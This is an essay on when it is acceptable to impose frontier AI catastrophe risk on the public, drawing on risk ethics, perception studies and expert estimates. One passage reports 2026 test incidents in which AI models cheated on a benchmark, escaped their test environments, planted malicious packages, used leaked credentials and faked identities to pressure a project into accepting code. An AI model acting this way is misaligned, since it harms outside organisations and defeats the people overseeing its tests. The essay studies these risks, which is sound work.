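# When is it acceptable to impose frontier AI risk on the public?

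## What does it mean to impose a risk, and what risks do AI developers impose?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and many AI researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, people who have never used the technology could die or lose their livelihoods because of it. Whether it is acceptable to expose them to that risk is a question in the ethics of risk, a part of moral philosophy that received little systematic work until recently. Regulators of power stations and chemical plants have faced the same kind of practical question for decades.

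In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the decision to release GPT-5 with a choice faced by a taxi passenger. The passenger is travelling with two close family members when the driver asks whether to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, but with a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. In Häggström's comparison, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also had to weigh a useful result against a chance of disaster when deciding whether to release GPT-5 in August 2025. But nobody had a reliable probability for the disaster, the stakes were vastly greater, and Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

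Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen the duty of restraint, though he doubts that a rule of individual consent could work on that scale. The point about stakes is the least secure, because the benefits grow along with the losses, and a product that helps many millions of people is worth more than five minutes. Häggström grants this but thinks the possible loss is still many orders of magnitude larger than the gain. GPT-5 came out that same month and no catastrophe followed, but this does little to show that the risk was acceptable, since a driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has still gambled with the passengers' lives.

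### Risk and its imposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical meanings of "risk". The standard one in many disciplines is an expectation value, which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, often counted in deaths. On that measure the bridge jump, with four people in the car, carries a risk of 0.04 deaths. But multiplying the two numbers hides the difference between a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people and the certain death of a thousand. Both come out at 1,000 expected deaths, though few people would regard them as the same. It is better to treat risk as the probability of a harm together with its severity, keeping the two numbers separate. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in much the same way, as Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) note.

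To impose a risk is to act, or adopt a policy, in a way that exposes other people to a chance of harm they did not choose. Häggström observes that anyone who crosses a street has some tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe; wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Since nobody can live without imposing some risk, doing so cannot be wrong in itself. When it is wrong, the reason must be something further, such as the size of the chance or the failure to ask the people exposed to it.

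Risk in this sense also depends on what people know when they act. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but their report closed by recommending further work. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so in one sense nobody was in danger from it. But those in charge did not know that when they went ahead with the test, and on the evidence they had, they took a chance with everyone's life.

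Safety regulators measure exposure in two ways and set numerical limits on each. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. Societal risk is the yearly probability that it kills many people in one event. An activity can pose a low individual risk and still a serious societal one. Suppose, to adapt a figure from Häggström, that running some AI system for a year had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's individual risk would be one in a million, less than most people's risk from traffic. The expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, but the actual toll would be either zero or eight billion.

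The time period also matters, because the chance of harm accumulates. A driver who kept jumping bridges, with a 1% chance of crashing each time, would more likely than not have crashed by the 69th jump. Häggström makes the same point about successive releases by rival companies, each of which might look tolerable on its own.

An accepted risk is one that people in fact live with, while an acceptable risk is one that somebody could justify to them. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems every week, which is some evidence that they accept the systems they use. But it is no evidence that anyone has justified to them the chance that the next systems will cause a catastrophe, let alone justified it to people who don't use AI.

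### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Any risk has people who decide on it, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it. Hermansson and Hansson (2007) built a method of ethical analysis on these roles in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*. Hansson (2018) turned it into a procedure in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. The analyst sorts the people concerned into roles, looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles, then deliberates about how risks and benefits fall on each person. One person can hold several roles, and the trouble tends to start when someone is exposed to a risk but neither decides on it nor benefits from it. Douglas and colleagues, who apply the scheme to AI, argue that such a person depends on the decision-maker and is open to domination, the term in republican political theory for being subject to another's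 power without a say in its use.

In Häggström's taxi, the people who decide, benefit and bear the risk are nearly the same. The passengers would gain the five minutes and would die in the crash, and they also decide, because the driver asks them. These roles begin to separate with a self-driving taxi, one of the examples that Douglas and colleagues use. The company decides how the car drives, the passengers get the ride, and pedestrians share the danger.

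With frontier AI, there is a much greater separation between the people who decide on the risk, those who benefit and those who are exposed. Executives and boards decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and governments have so far had less power over these decisions. Owners and employees profit. Users benefit too, but use is very uneven. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Exposure to the worst outcomes does not depend on whether someone uses AI. A farmer in a district where hardly anyone uses it probably lives further from a hospital than a programmer in San Francisco, and is just as exposed to an engineered pandemic.

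Specialists see a similar split between who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate seven kinds of actor on five-point scales. Across nearly all of 24 risks, the median vulnerability rating for users and the affected public was 4 to 5. For responsibility, the affected public mostly scored 2 to 3 and developers of general-purpose AI 4 to 5. This gap is ordinary in itself, since airline passengers also die in crashes that engineers and regulators have a duty to prevent. But aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to hold those responsible accountable to those at risk, and Saeri and colleagues judge that comparable arrangements for AI are at an early stage or absent.

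Developers can reply that they would also die if an AI system killed everyone. This gives them a reason to be careful that the owner of a polluting factory who lives upwind of it does not have. But nobody thinks the taxi driver is entitled to jump without asking just because the driver would also die in the crash. The gains may also be unequal. Someone who expects a large share of them may reasonably take a gamble that is bad for a person who faces the same risk but has little to gain.

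### What developers impose

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

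The most serious malfunction is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot stop it. Häggström argues that this risk should be taken seriously because a machine could, perhaps soon, far surpass humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world, and may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless its makers align its goals with human values. Systemic risks include upheaval in the labour market and a loss of human autonomy.

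A developer's part in the harm differs between misuse, loss of control and social disruption. In misuse, an attacker uses the system to commit a crime and so shares the blame. Loss of control may involve no attacker, and social disruption can happen even when systems work as their developers intended.

### How probable is a catastrophe?

Estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both ends of the range, along with a large survey of researchers by the group AI Impacts. Saeri and colleagues add their own panel's figures and one from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-range forecasting exercise. The figures differ in who made them, in the event they concern and in the period they cover:

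| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe from AI | Open | 99% | Personal judgement, cited by Field |
| Häggström | Human extinction from AI | Open | Well into double-digit percentages | Personal judgement |
| AI Impacts respondents | Catastrophic outcomes from AI progress | Open | Roughly 40% of them gave more than 10% | Survey of thousands of conference authors, cited by Field |
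| Panel of Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% | Average over experts after three rounds |
| Forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | Roughly 3% | Forecasts, cited by Saeri and colleagues |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Existential catastrophe from AI | Open | Effectively zero | Personal judgement, cited by Field |

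Heads of AI companies have given estimates too. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. That is 25 times the taxi driver's figure, though the harm he described is much vaguer.

The expert panel run by Saeri and colleagues is the most careful recent attempt to estimate these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk within their competence. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and every risk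 stayed at 5% or more.

"Catastrophe" here includes events far less severe than extinction; a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would count. Adding the 24 figures together would not give the chance that at least one of these catastrophes occurs, because the risks overlap, and the panel did not estimate that chance separately. The experts had also chosen to answer a survey about AI risk, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard that estimates of 2% and 20% would meet.

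Field's own survey of 111 AI experts helps explain the spread. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Respondents tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and the least worried knew the least about AI safety research. Field infers that unfamiliarity with this research makes experts more sceptical, but the influence could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read it. The sample is also limited, because only one in ten of those invited replied and only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

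All of these numbers are judgements, not based on observed frequencies. An engineer who reports that a valve fails once in a thousand uses can consult a record of valves, but there is no record of societies that built machines more capable than themselves. Decision theorists call a choice one "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a precise figure from an expert does not turn a choice under uncertainty into one under risk, because experts have been wrong before and a rational decision-maker allows for that.

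Not knowing the probability of harm does not justify treating it as zero. A driver who does not know whether the chance of a crash is one in ten or one in ten thousand has a worse case for running a red light than one who knows it is one in a hundred. Häggström therefore puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. A sceptic may fairly reply that anyone can imagine a danger that can't be measured, so developers should bear this burden only if there is some positive evidence that this danger is real.

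Events in 2026 gave modest evidence of these risks, when models being tested entered the computer systems of real outside organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an OpenAI agent had reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, while configuration errors had let Anthropic's and Meta's models out. Anthropic disclosed four incidents. In the one that concerned it most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026)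 reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three websites. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer's project into accepting malicious code. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. These incidents do not measure the probability of a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. But the tests reached people who had no part in deciding how they were run.

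## Which risks do people accept, and which kind is AI risk?

Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power stations do, yet many people find the power stations more frightening. Since the late 1960s, some researchers have tried to explain such differences by studying the dangers people already live with, and others by asking people which risks they find acceptable.

### Reading acceptance from accident records

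In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society uses trial and error to find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms. When a new technology kills too many people for the benefit it offers, people demand changes or stop using it. The death rate from a long-established technology should therefore show how much risk people will tolerate for its benefits. Economists call a preference inferred from what people do a revealed preference.

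Starr estimated the death rate and dollar benefit of several voluntary and involuntary activities. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reports that, in Starr's results, people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as deadly and still be acceptable. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for how much risk people accept. As car travel became safer, more people took it up, until nearly everyone travelled by car and the risk settled close to that of dying from disease.

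If these patterns held, a regulator could use them to calculate a limit. Suppose people freely choose a sport that kills one in 10,000 participants each year. The limit for an involuntary activity of equal benefit would then be one death per 10 million people each year.

But when Otway and Cohen refitted the same data, much of the numerical pattern disappeared. The cube law came partly from mining, where accident rates rose steeply with wages. But miners would earn something even in a safe job, and after Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic pay, the rest of the wage rose roughly in proportion to the risk. The best-fitting power was 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and about 6 for involuntary ones, though the second figure rested on only three points (cars, airlines and electricity) because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth, natural hazards. On these figures, doubling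 the benefit multiplies the tolerable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. The two fitted curves also cross, so no single ratio can describe the gap between them.

The benefits were hard to estimate too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while Otway and Cohen estimated about $100 by another, equally reasonable method. If tolerable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the tolerable risk a thousandfold, as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. The evidence for the disease yardstick was also weak. Disposable income rose about fourfold while car travel was spreading, so people may have started driving because they could afford cars.

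Otway and Cohen accepted that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk, but rejected the precision of Starr's results. They also noted that Starr had attached caveats that later readers often dropped. AI raises a further difficulty, because trial and error works only if society survives the errors and can correct them. If the first serious accident with a technology could kill most of humanity, no accident record can show beforehand how much of that risk people would tolerate.

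### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried the other approach, called expressed preference. They questioned 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, and they describe the method in detail in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016).

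The participants considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged how risky each one was and others how beneficial, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave an acceptable risk. For example, a technology that scored 50 for risk and that participants thought should be five times safer had an acceptable risk of 10.

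In 1978 the participants called the current risk too high in half of their judgements, about right in 40% and lower than necessary in 10%. They saw no clear relation between an activity's risk and its benefit. But they would accept more risk from activities with more benefit, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. This supports a weak version of Starr's idea, in which people would accept more risk for more benefit, though the risks they live with do not follow that pattern.

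Everyone also rated each activity on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far a person can avoid harm by skill or care
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
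- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Perceived risk had almost no correlation with voluntariness (0.08), but a correlation of 0.64 with dread. So people did not think a risk larger just because it was involuntary. This does not refute Starr, since someone can think a risk small and still object to having it imposed.

By 2013, the ranking of the 30 risks had changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, but participants now called only 26% of the risks too high. With the other characteristics held constant, each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale was associated with about 10 more points of perceived risk. The highest average perceived risk for any item was 77. The 10-point estimate is fragile because the model used nine overlapping predictors and only 30 activities.

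### Dread and unknown risk

Many of the nine scales overlap. In 2013, for example, risks that seemed unknown to the people exposed usually seemed less well known to science too. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues used factor analysis to reduce this overlap. The technique finds the weighted combination of the nine scales that accounts for the most variation among the 30 activities. It then finds another combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. Each combination is a factor, and a scale's loading is its correlation with that factor. The researchers name each factor based on the scales that load heavily on it.

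The loadings below come from Fox-Glassman and Weber, with signs arranged so that a positive number always indicates the quality in the left-hand column.

| Quality of the risk | Factor 1, 1978 | Factor 2, 1978 | Factor 1 (unknown), 2013 | Factor 2 (dread), 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
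| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of variation explained | 59% | 21% | 47% | 37% |

In the 1978 study, nearly every risk characteristic except fatality loaded on a single factor, meaning that these characteristics tended to vary together. Involuntary risks on the list also tended to be new, poorly understood and hard to control, so it is hard to tell from these activities which of those qualities people minded. The same problem affects Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary activities. In later work, Slovic and colleagues found two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, which became the standard division. Dread risk combines a lack of control, catastrophic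 and fatal effects, a feeling of dread, and an unequal distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe, and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed.

Larger and more recent studies only partly support this two-factor map. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. One factor, mostly dread, explained much more of the variation in ratings than any other and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second factor explained little more than the third, fourth or fifth. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together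 in all four cases. The nine characteristics are therefore a safer guide to AI than the two factors, though neither shows whether dread or unfamiliarity is a good reason to refuse a risk.

### Where frontier AI falls

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or video. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards on nine scales similar to those used in 1978. Most of the hazards, including malware and identity theft, scored high on dread and low on unknown risk. Only generative AI scored high on both, yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven.

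In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that people gave lower risk scores to hazards that ranked high on the unknown factor. But the Italian workers were rating an everyday tool, and they might have answered very differently if asked about an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. A better way to judge what kind of risk frontier AI is would be to consider each characteristic separately, with catastrophe in mind, and compare it with the American ratings from 2013.

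Frontier AI is probably newer and less well understood by science than anything on the 1978 list. In 2013, participants rated nuclear power the newest of the 30 risks, yet its score was 3.7, near the middle of a scale from 1 (new) to 7 (old). They also thought science understood all 30 fairly well, rating none above 3.2 on a scale where 7 means unknown. AI experts, by contrast, cannot agree even roughly on how probable a catastrophe is. The people exposed to the risk are unlikely to know more than the experts, and the Italian workers found AI the least familiar of the seven hazards.

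Nuclear power also had the lowest score for personal control, at 2.2 out of 7. An AI catastrophe belongs at least as low, since people can't protect themselves from it by avoiding AI. On the scale from chronic to catastrophic, commercial aviation and nuclear power both scored about 6. AI would score higher, but the scale leaves too little room above them to rate human extinction as far worse than an air crash that kills 300 people.

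How soon and how deadly AI's effects would be depends on which harm people have in mind. A cyberattack on a hospital could kill patients within hours, while an AI system that escaped human control might do no visible harm for years. Most AI mishaps, such as a wrong answer to a homework question, are not fatal.

Dread is the hardest characteristic to assess for AI risk. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks, from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought existential catastrophes less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People worried more about present harms such as job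 loss and discrimination than about threats to humanity, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Dramatic warnings did not remove their concern about present harms. People can evidently think an outcome terrible without dreading it much, perhaps because they think it unlikely or far away.

The public nonetheless sees more danger in AI than experts do. The voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated the 18 risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the gap in likelihood was wider for existential risks. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in Germany in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100% to +100%, 1,100 members of the public put the average risk at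 35% and the average benefit at −5%, while 119 academic AI experts put them at 19% and 15%. The public was also more inclined than the experts to expect that AI would destroy humanity or that people would lose control of it.

The two groups also weighed risk differently. When Brauner and colleagues modelled how people judged AI overall, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. So even if everyone agreed on the facts, experts might approve of a system that the public would reject. But neither expert sample is representative of the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 authors to recruit their 120 experts, and Brauner and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts, mostly in Germany.

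Better information may not close the gap. GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, finds that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also worry more about particular risks.

Frontier AI is hardest to classify by voluntariness. On a scale where 1 is voluntary, smoking scored 1.7 in 2013, cars 3.0 and nuclear power 5.1. Participants were told to choose a score near the middle when people take on some of the risks voluntarily and others not. Cars fit this description because drivers choose the danger and pedestrians mostly do not. AI would probably score near the middle too, but the same person often accepts some of its risks and not others. Someone who uses a chatbot every day accepts the risk of bad advice from it, but has not accepted the risk that a stranger will use a later model to design a pathogen. Users help pay for the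 later model, so they are not mere bystanders, but cancelling one subscription would barely reduce the danger.

### Accepted risks that nobody would call acceptable

Starr's method treats the risks people put up with as acceptable to them. The 1978 participants lived in a society that tolerated all 30 activities, but they thought half of the risks were too high. At least by their own account, they were putting up with risks they did not find acceptable.

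One possible reason is ignorance. Otway and Cohen point out that accident records show how dangerous an activity was but not how dangerous people believed it to be. If workers in a dusty factory have never heard that the dust causes cancer, their staying in the job doesn't show that they accept the risk. Starr also saw that authorities or dogma could distort the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

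Surveys also have weaknesses: respondents can demand more safety without giving anything up for it, and their answers can be erratic. In 2013 participants rated handguns the most dangerous of the 30 items but thought their current risk was about right, while they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. Taken literally, those answers would make poor safety policy. They are better evidence of which features of a risk trouble people than of how much risk is acceptable.

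Starr's later work gave more weight to public attitudes, holding that the acceptance of a risk can't be separated from how people perceive it, as Khlaaf and West (2025) describe in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risk and leave the decision about it to others. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have overstepped this limit by setting the tolerable level themselves. They also regard existential risk from AI as speculative, which many of the experts surveyed would dispute. But their objection to letting developers decide would be at least as strong if the risk were real.

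The other reason people live with risks they don't find acceptable is that they lack the power to avoid them. Families may stay beside a chemical plant because they cannot afford to move. With AI, even people who could stop using it would lose the benefits and still face nearly all of the risk. So someone who finds the risk of catastrophe outrageous still has good reason to use AI, and its popularity doesn't show how much of that risk its users would accept.

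## Are involuntary, catastrophic and unfamiliar risks worse, or do they only seem worse?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of environmental risks with that of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, polluted waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated a high concern. The experts gave a high rating to indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, but the public ranked it near the bottom. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein starts from this gap in *The Laws of Fear* (2001). Either the public had its facts wrong, or it cared about something the experts left out.

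### Errors or values?

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who helped run the 1978 survey, thinks ordinary people have a "rival rationality". Experts mostly count expected deaths, while ordinary people also ask whether a risk is imposed, catastrophic, unfairly shared or new. On this view, someone can accept one risk and reject another with the same expected death toll without making a mistake.

Sunstein replies that much of the disagreement comes from error. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes, partly because they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The researchers also supplied the scales that Slovic's participants used, so the participants did not volunteer their own reasons. Someone who believes that pesticides kill many people will probably rate them badly on every scale, so the ratings may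 result from the fear instead of explaining it. Some rankings also do not fit the theory. Participants ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th among 90 hazards, though both are voluntary.

People may also see a risk without seeing the drawbacks of removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools strip out asbestos, then changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. Sunstein's remedy, in a later book, was to give more power to experts who are insulated from politics and use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's expected harms and benefits in money.

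Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argued that people's fears express their cultural worldviews, meaning their ideas of what a good society looks like. If so, relying on expert analysis keeps people's values out of the law along with their factual mistakes. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that this cultural influence results from the limits of human reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, held that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions. But a belief that expresses a worldview can still be false, as when someone wrongly thinks a vaccine is deadly because their friends distrust the government.

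One way to separate errors from values is to correct the facts and see whether the objection remains. Sunstein accepts that values which survive reflection should shape policy, and calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse". For example, *Bad Deaths* (Sunstein, 1997) gives extra weight to deaths that involve unusual suffering. So the two sides differ mainly over how much public fear would remain once the facts were corrected.

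A further problem with the technocratic remedy is that AI experts have no agreed figure with which to correct the public, since their estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from almost zero to near certainty. Toxicologists, by contrast, can correct the public's beliefs about pesticides because they have data. Sunstein's warning about vivid images still applies to AI, though. People will pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which would cover terrorism too. Someone who pictures a machine uprising from a film could easily make the same kind of mistake about AI.

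### Is an involuntary risk worse?

Starr thought people accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. In an analysis of arsenic rules, the EPA tried a far smaller adjustment, adding 7% to the monetary value of the risk because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable. We would need to know what is wrong with an involuntary risk to choose between such figures.

The absence of choice can't be all that makes involuntary risks worse, since people choose nearly every risk in some weak sense. Nobody has to fly, and people who breathe dirty city air could move. Sunstein suggests asking instead whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be to avoid. By that test, a family that would have to give up its jobs to escape smog has hardly chosen to breathe it.

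Control seems to matter less. Airline passengers have no control over the plane, but one who knew the risk and could easily have taken a train has little ground for complaint against a careful airline. Lack of control makes people anxious, but it matters morally mainly when it leaves them no reasonable way to avoid harm.

Whether it is acceptable to impose a risk depends on more than how hard the risk is to avoid. Suppose a drunk driver speeds through a village every Friday night and all the villagers know it. They could easily avoid the danger by staying indoors, but the driver has no right to make them do so. It also matters who benefits. An ambulance that runs a red light may endanger a pedestrian as much as a street racer does, but the pedestrian may need an ambulance one day and gains nothing from the race.

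These cases suggest that being involuntary does not make a harm itself worse. This fits the 1978 finding that people did not think a risk was larger just because it was involuntary. If radon and a company's radioactive waste killed equal numbers of people, a health agency should spend its money wherever it would save more lives. But only the families of those killed by the waste would have a complaint against someone, because radon comes naturally from rock.

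An AI developer is like the company, not the health agency. Many of the people at risk from a catastrophe know little about the danger, none can avoid it at any price, and some gain almost nothing from AI. These people have a strong complaint, but these cases give no basis for converting it into a multiplier of 1,000 or of 1.07.

### One certain death or a small chance of a hundred

Suppose 100 people face one of three dangers. In the lottery, exactly one person, chosen at random, dies. In the separate gambles, each person has an independent 1% chance of dying. In the shared gamble, there is a 1% chance that all 100 die and a 99% chance that nobody does.

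| | Expected deaths | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that all 100 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate gambles | 1 | 1% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| Shared gamble | 1 | 1% | 99% | 1% |

Someone who counts only expected deaths, or looks only at each person's prospects beforehand, will be indifferent between the three. Catastrophe aversion, a preference for spreading the same expected deaths over smaller events, favours the lottery, because it can never kill more than one person. A concern for equal outcomes favours the shared gamble, because either everybody lives or everybody dies.

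Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proved that catastrophe aversion also conflicts with a concern for equal chances. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives a simple example with two people. Either Ann dies for certain, or Ann and Bob each face an independent 50% chance of death. Both options have one expected death, but the second seems fairer.

Now let u(n) be the value of an outcome in which n people die. Ann's certain death has the value u(1). The separate risks have the value ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2), because there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one person does and a 25% chance that both do. Preferring the separate risks means that this sum is greater than u(1), which simplifies to:

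½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

So anyone who prefers the separate risks on these terms must also prefer a coin toss that kills either both people or neither over the certain death of one, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

The proof assumes that the value of an outcome depends only on how many people die. Condemning Ann is then no better or worse than drawing lots between Ann and Bob, since one person dies either way. But the draw gives them equal chances, which is why the 100-person lottery is fair beforehand and unequal only afterwards. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later distinguished ex ante equity, which concerns people's prospects, from ex post equity, which concerns outcomes.

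Keeney also assumed that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) point out that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, which tend to kill people together. If an AI system might kill everyone, people already share that risk about equally, so reducing it need not make their chances less equal. Reducing the risk would conflict with equity only if the precautions placed heavy losses on a few people.

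Surveys do not show that most people are averse to catastrophes in this sense. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed the evidence and found more against catastrophe aversion than for it. In a survey of 222 people about accidents on the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% thought the reverse. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982), 100 of 118 people preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person in 100 to the separate gambles, but in a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the gambles.

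Most of these studies concern fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, so they reveal little about attitudes to the loss of a country or a species. People may also become numb as the death toll grows, so the thousandth death moves them less than the tenth. If so, catastrophes may seem less bad to people than they are.

There are reasons for choosing either the lottery or the shared gamble. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective, should fly together. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but flying together nearly removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others. By contrast, Stefánsson's Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. If both die, the village also loses its medical care, so it has good reason to prefer the certain loss of one doctor to an even chance of losing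 both.

So bunching deaths together makes the outcome worse when losing the group destroys something that other people depend on, but it does not seem to make the deaths worse in itself.

### When the group is everyone

A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 80 million. Humanity recovered from the Spanish flu, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. Schelling's reasoning also fails here, since having nobody left to grieve would not make extinction any less bad.

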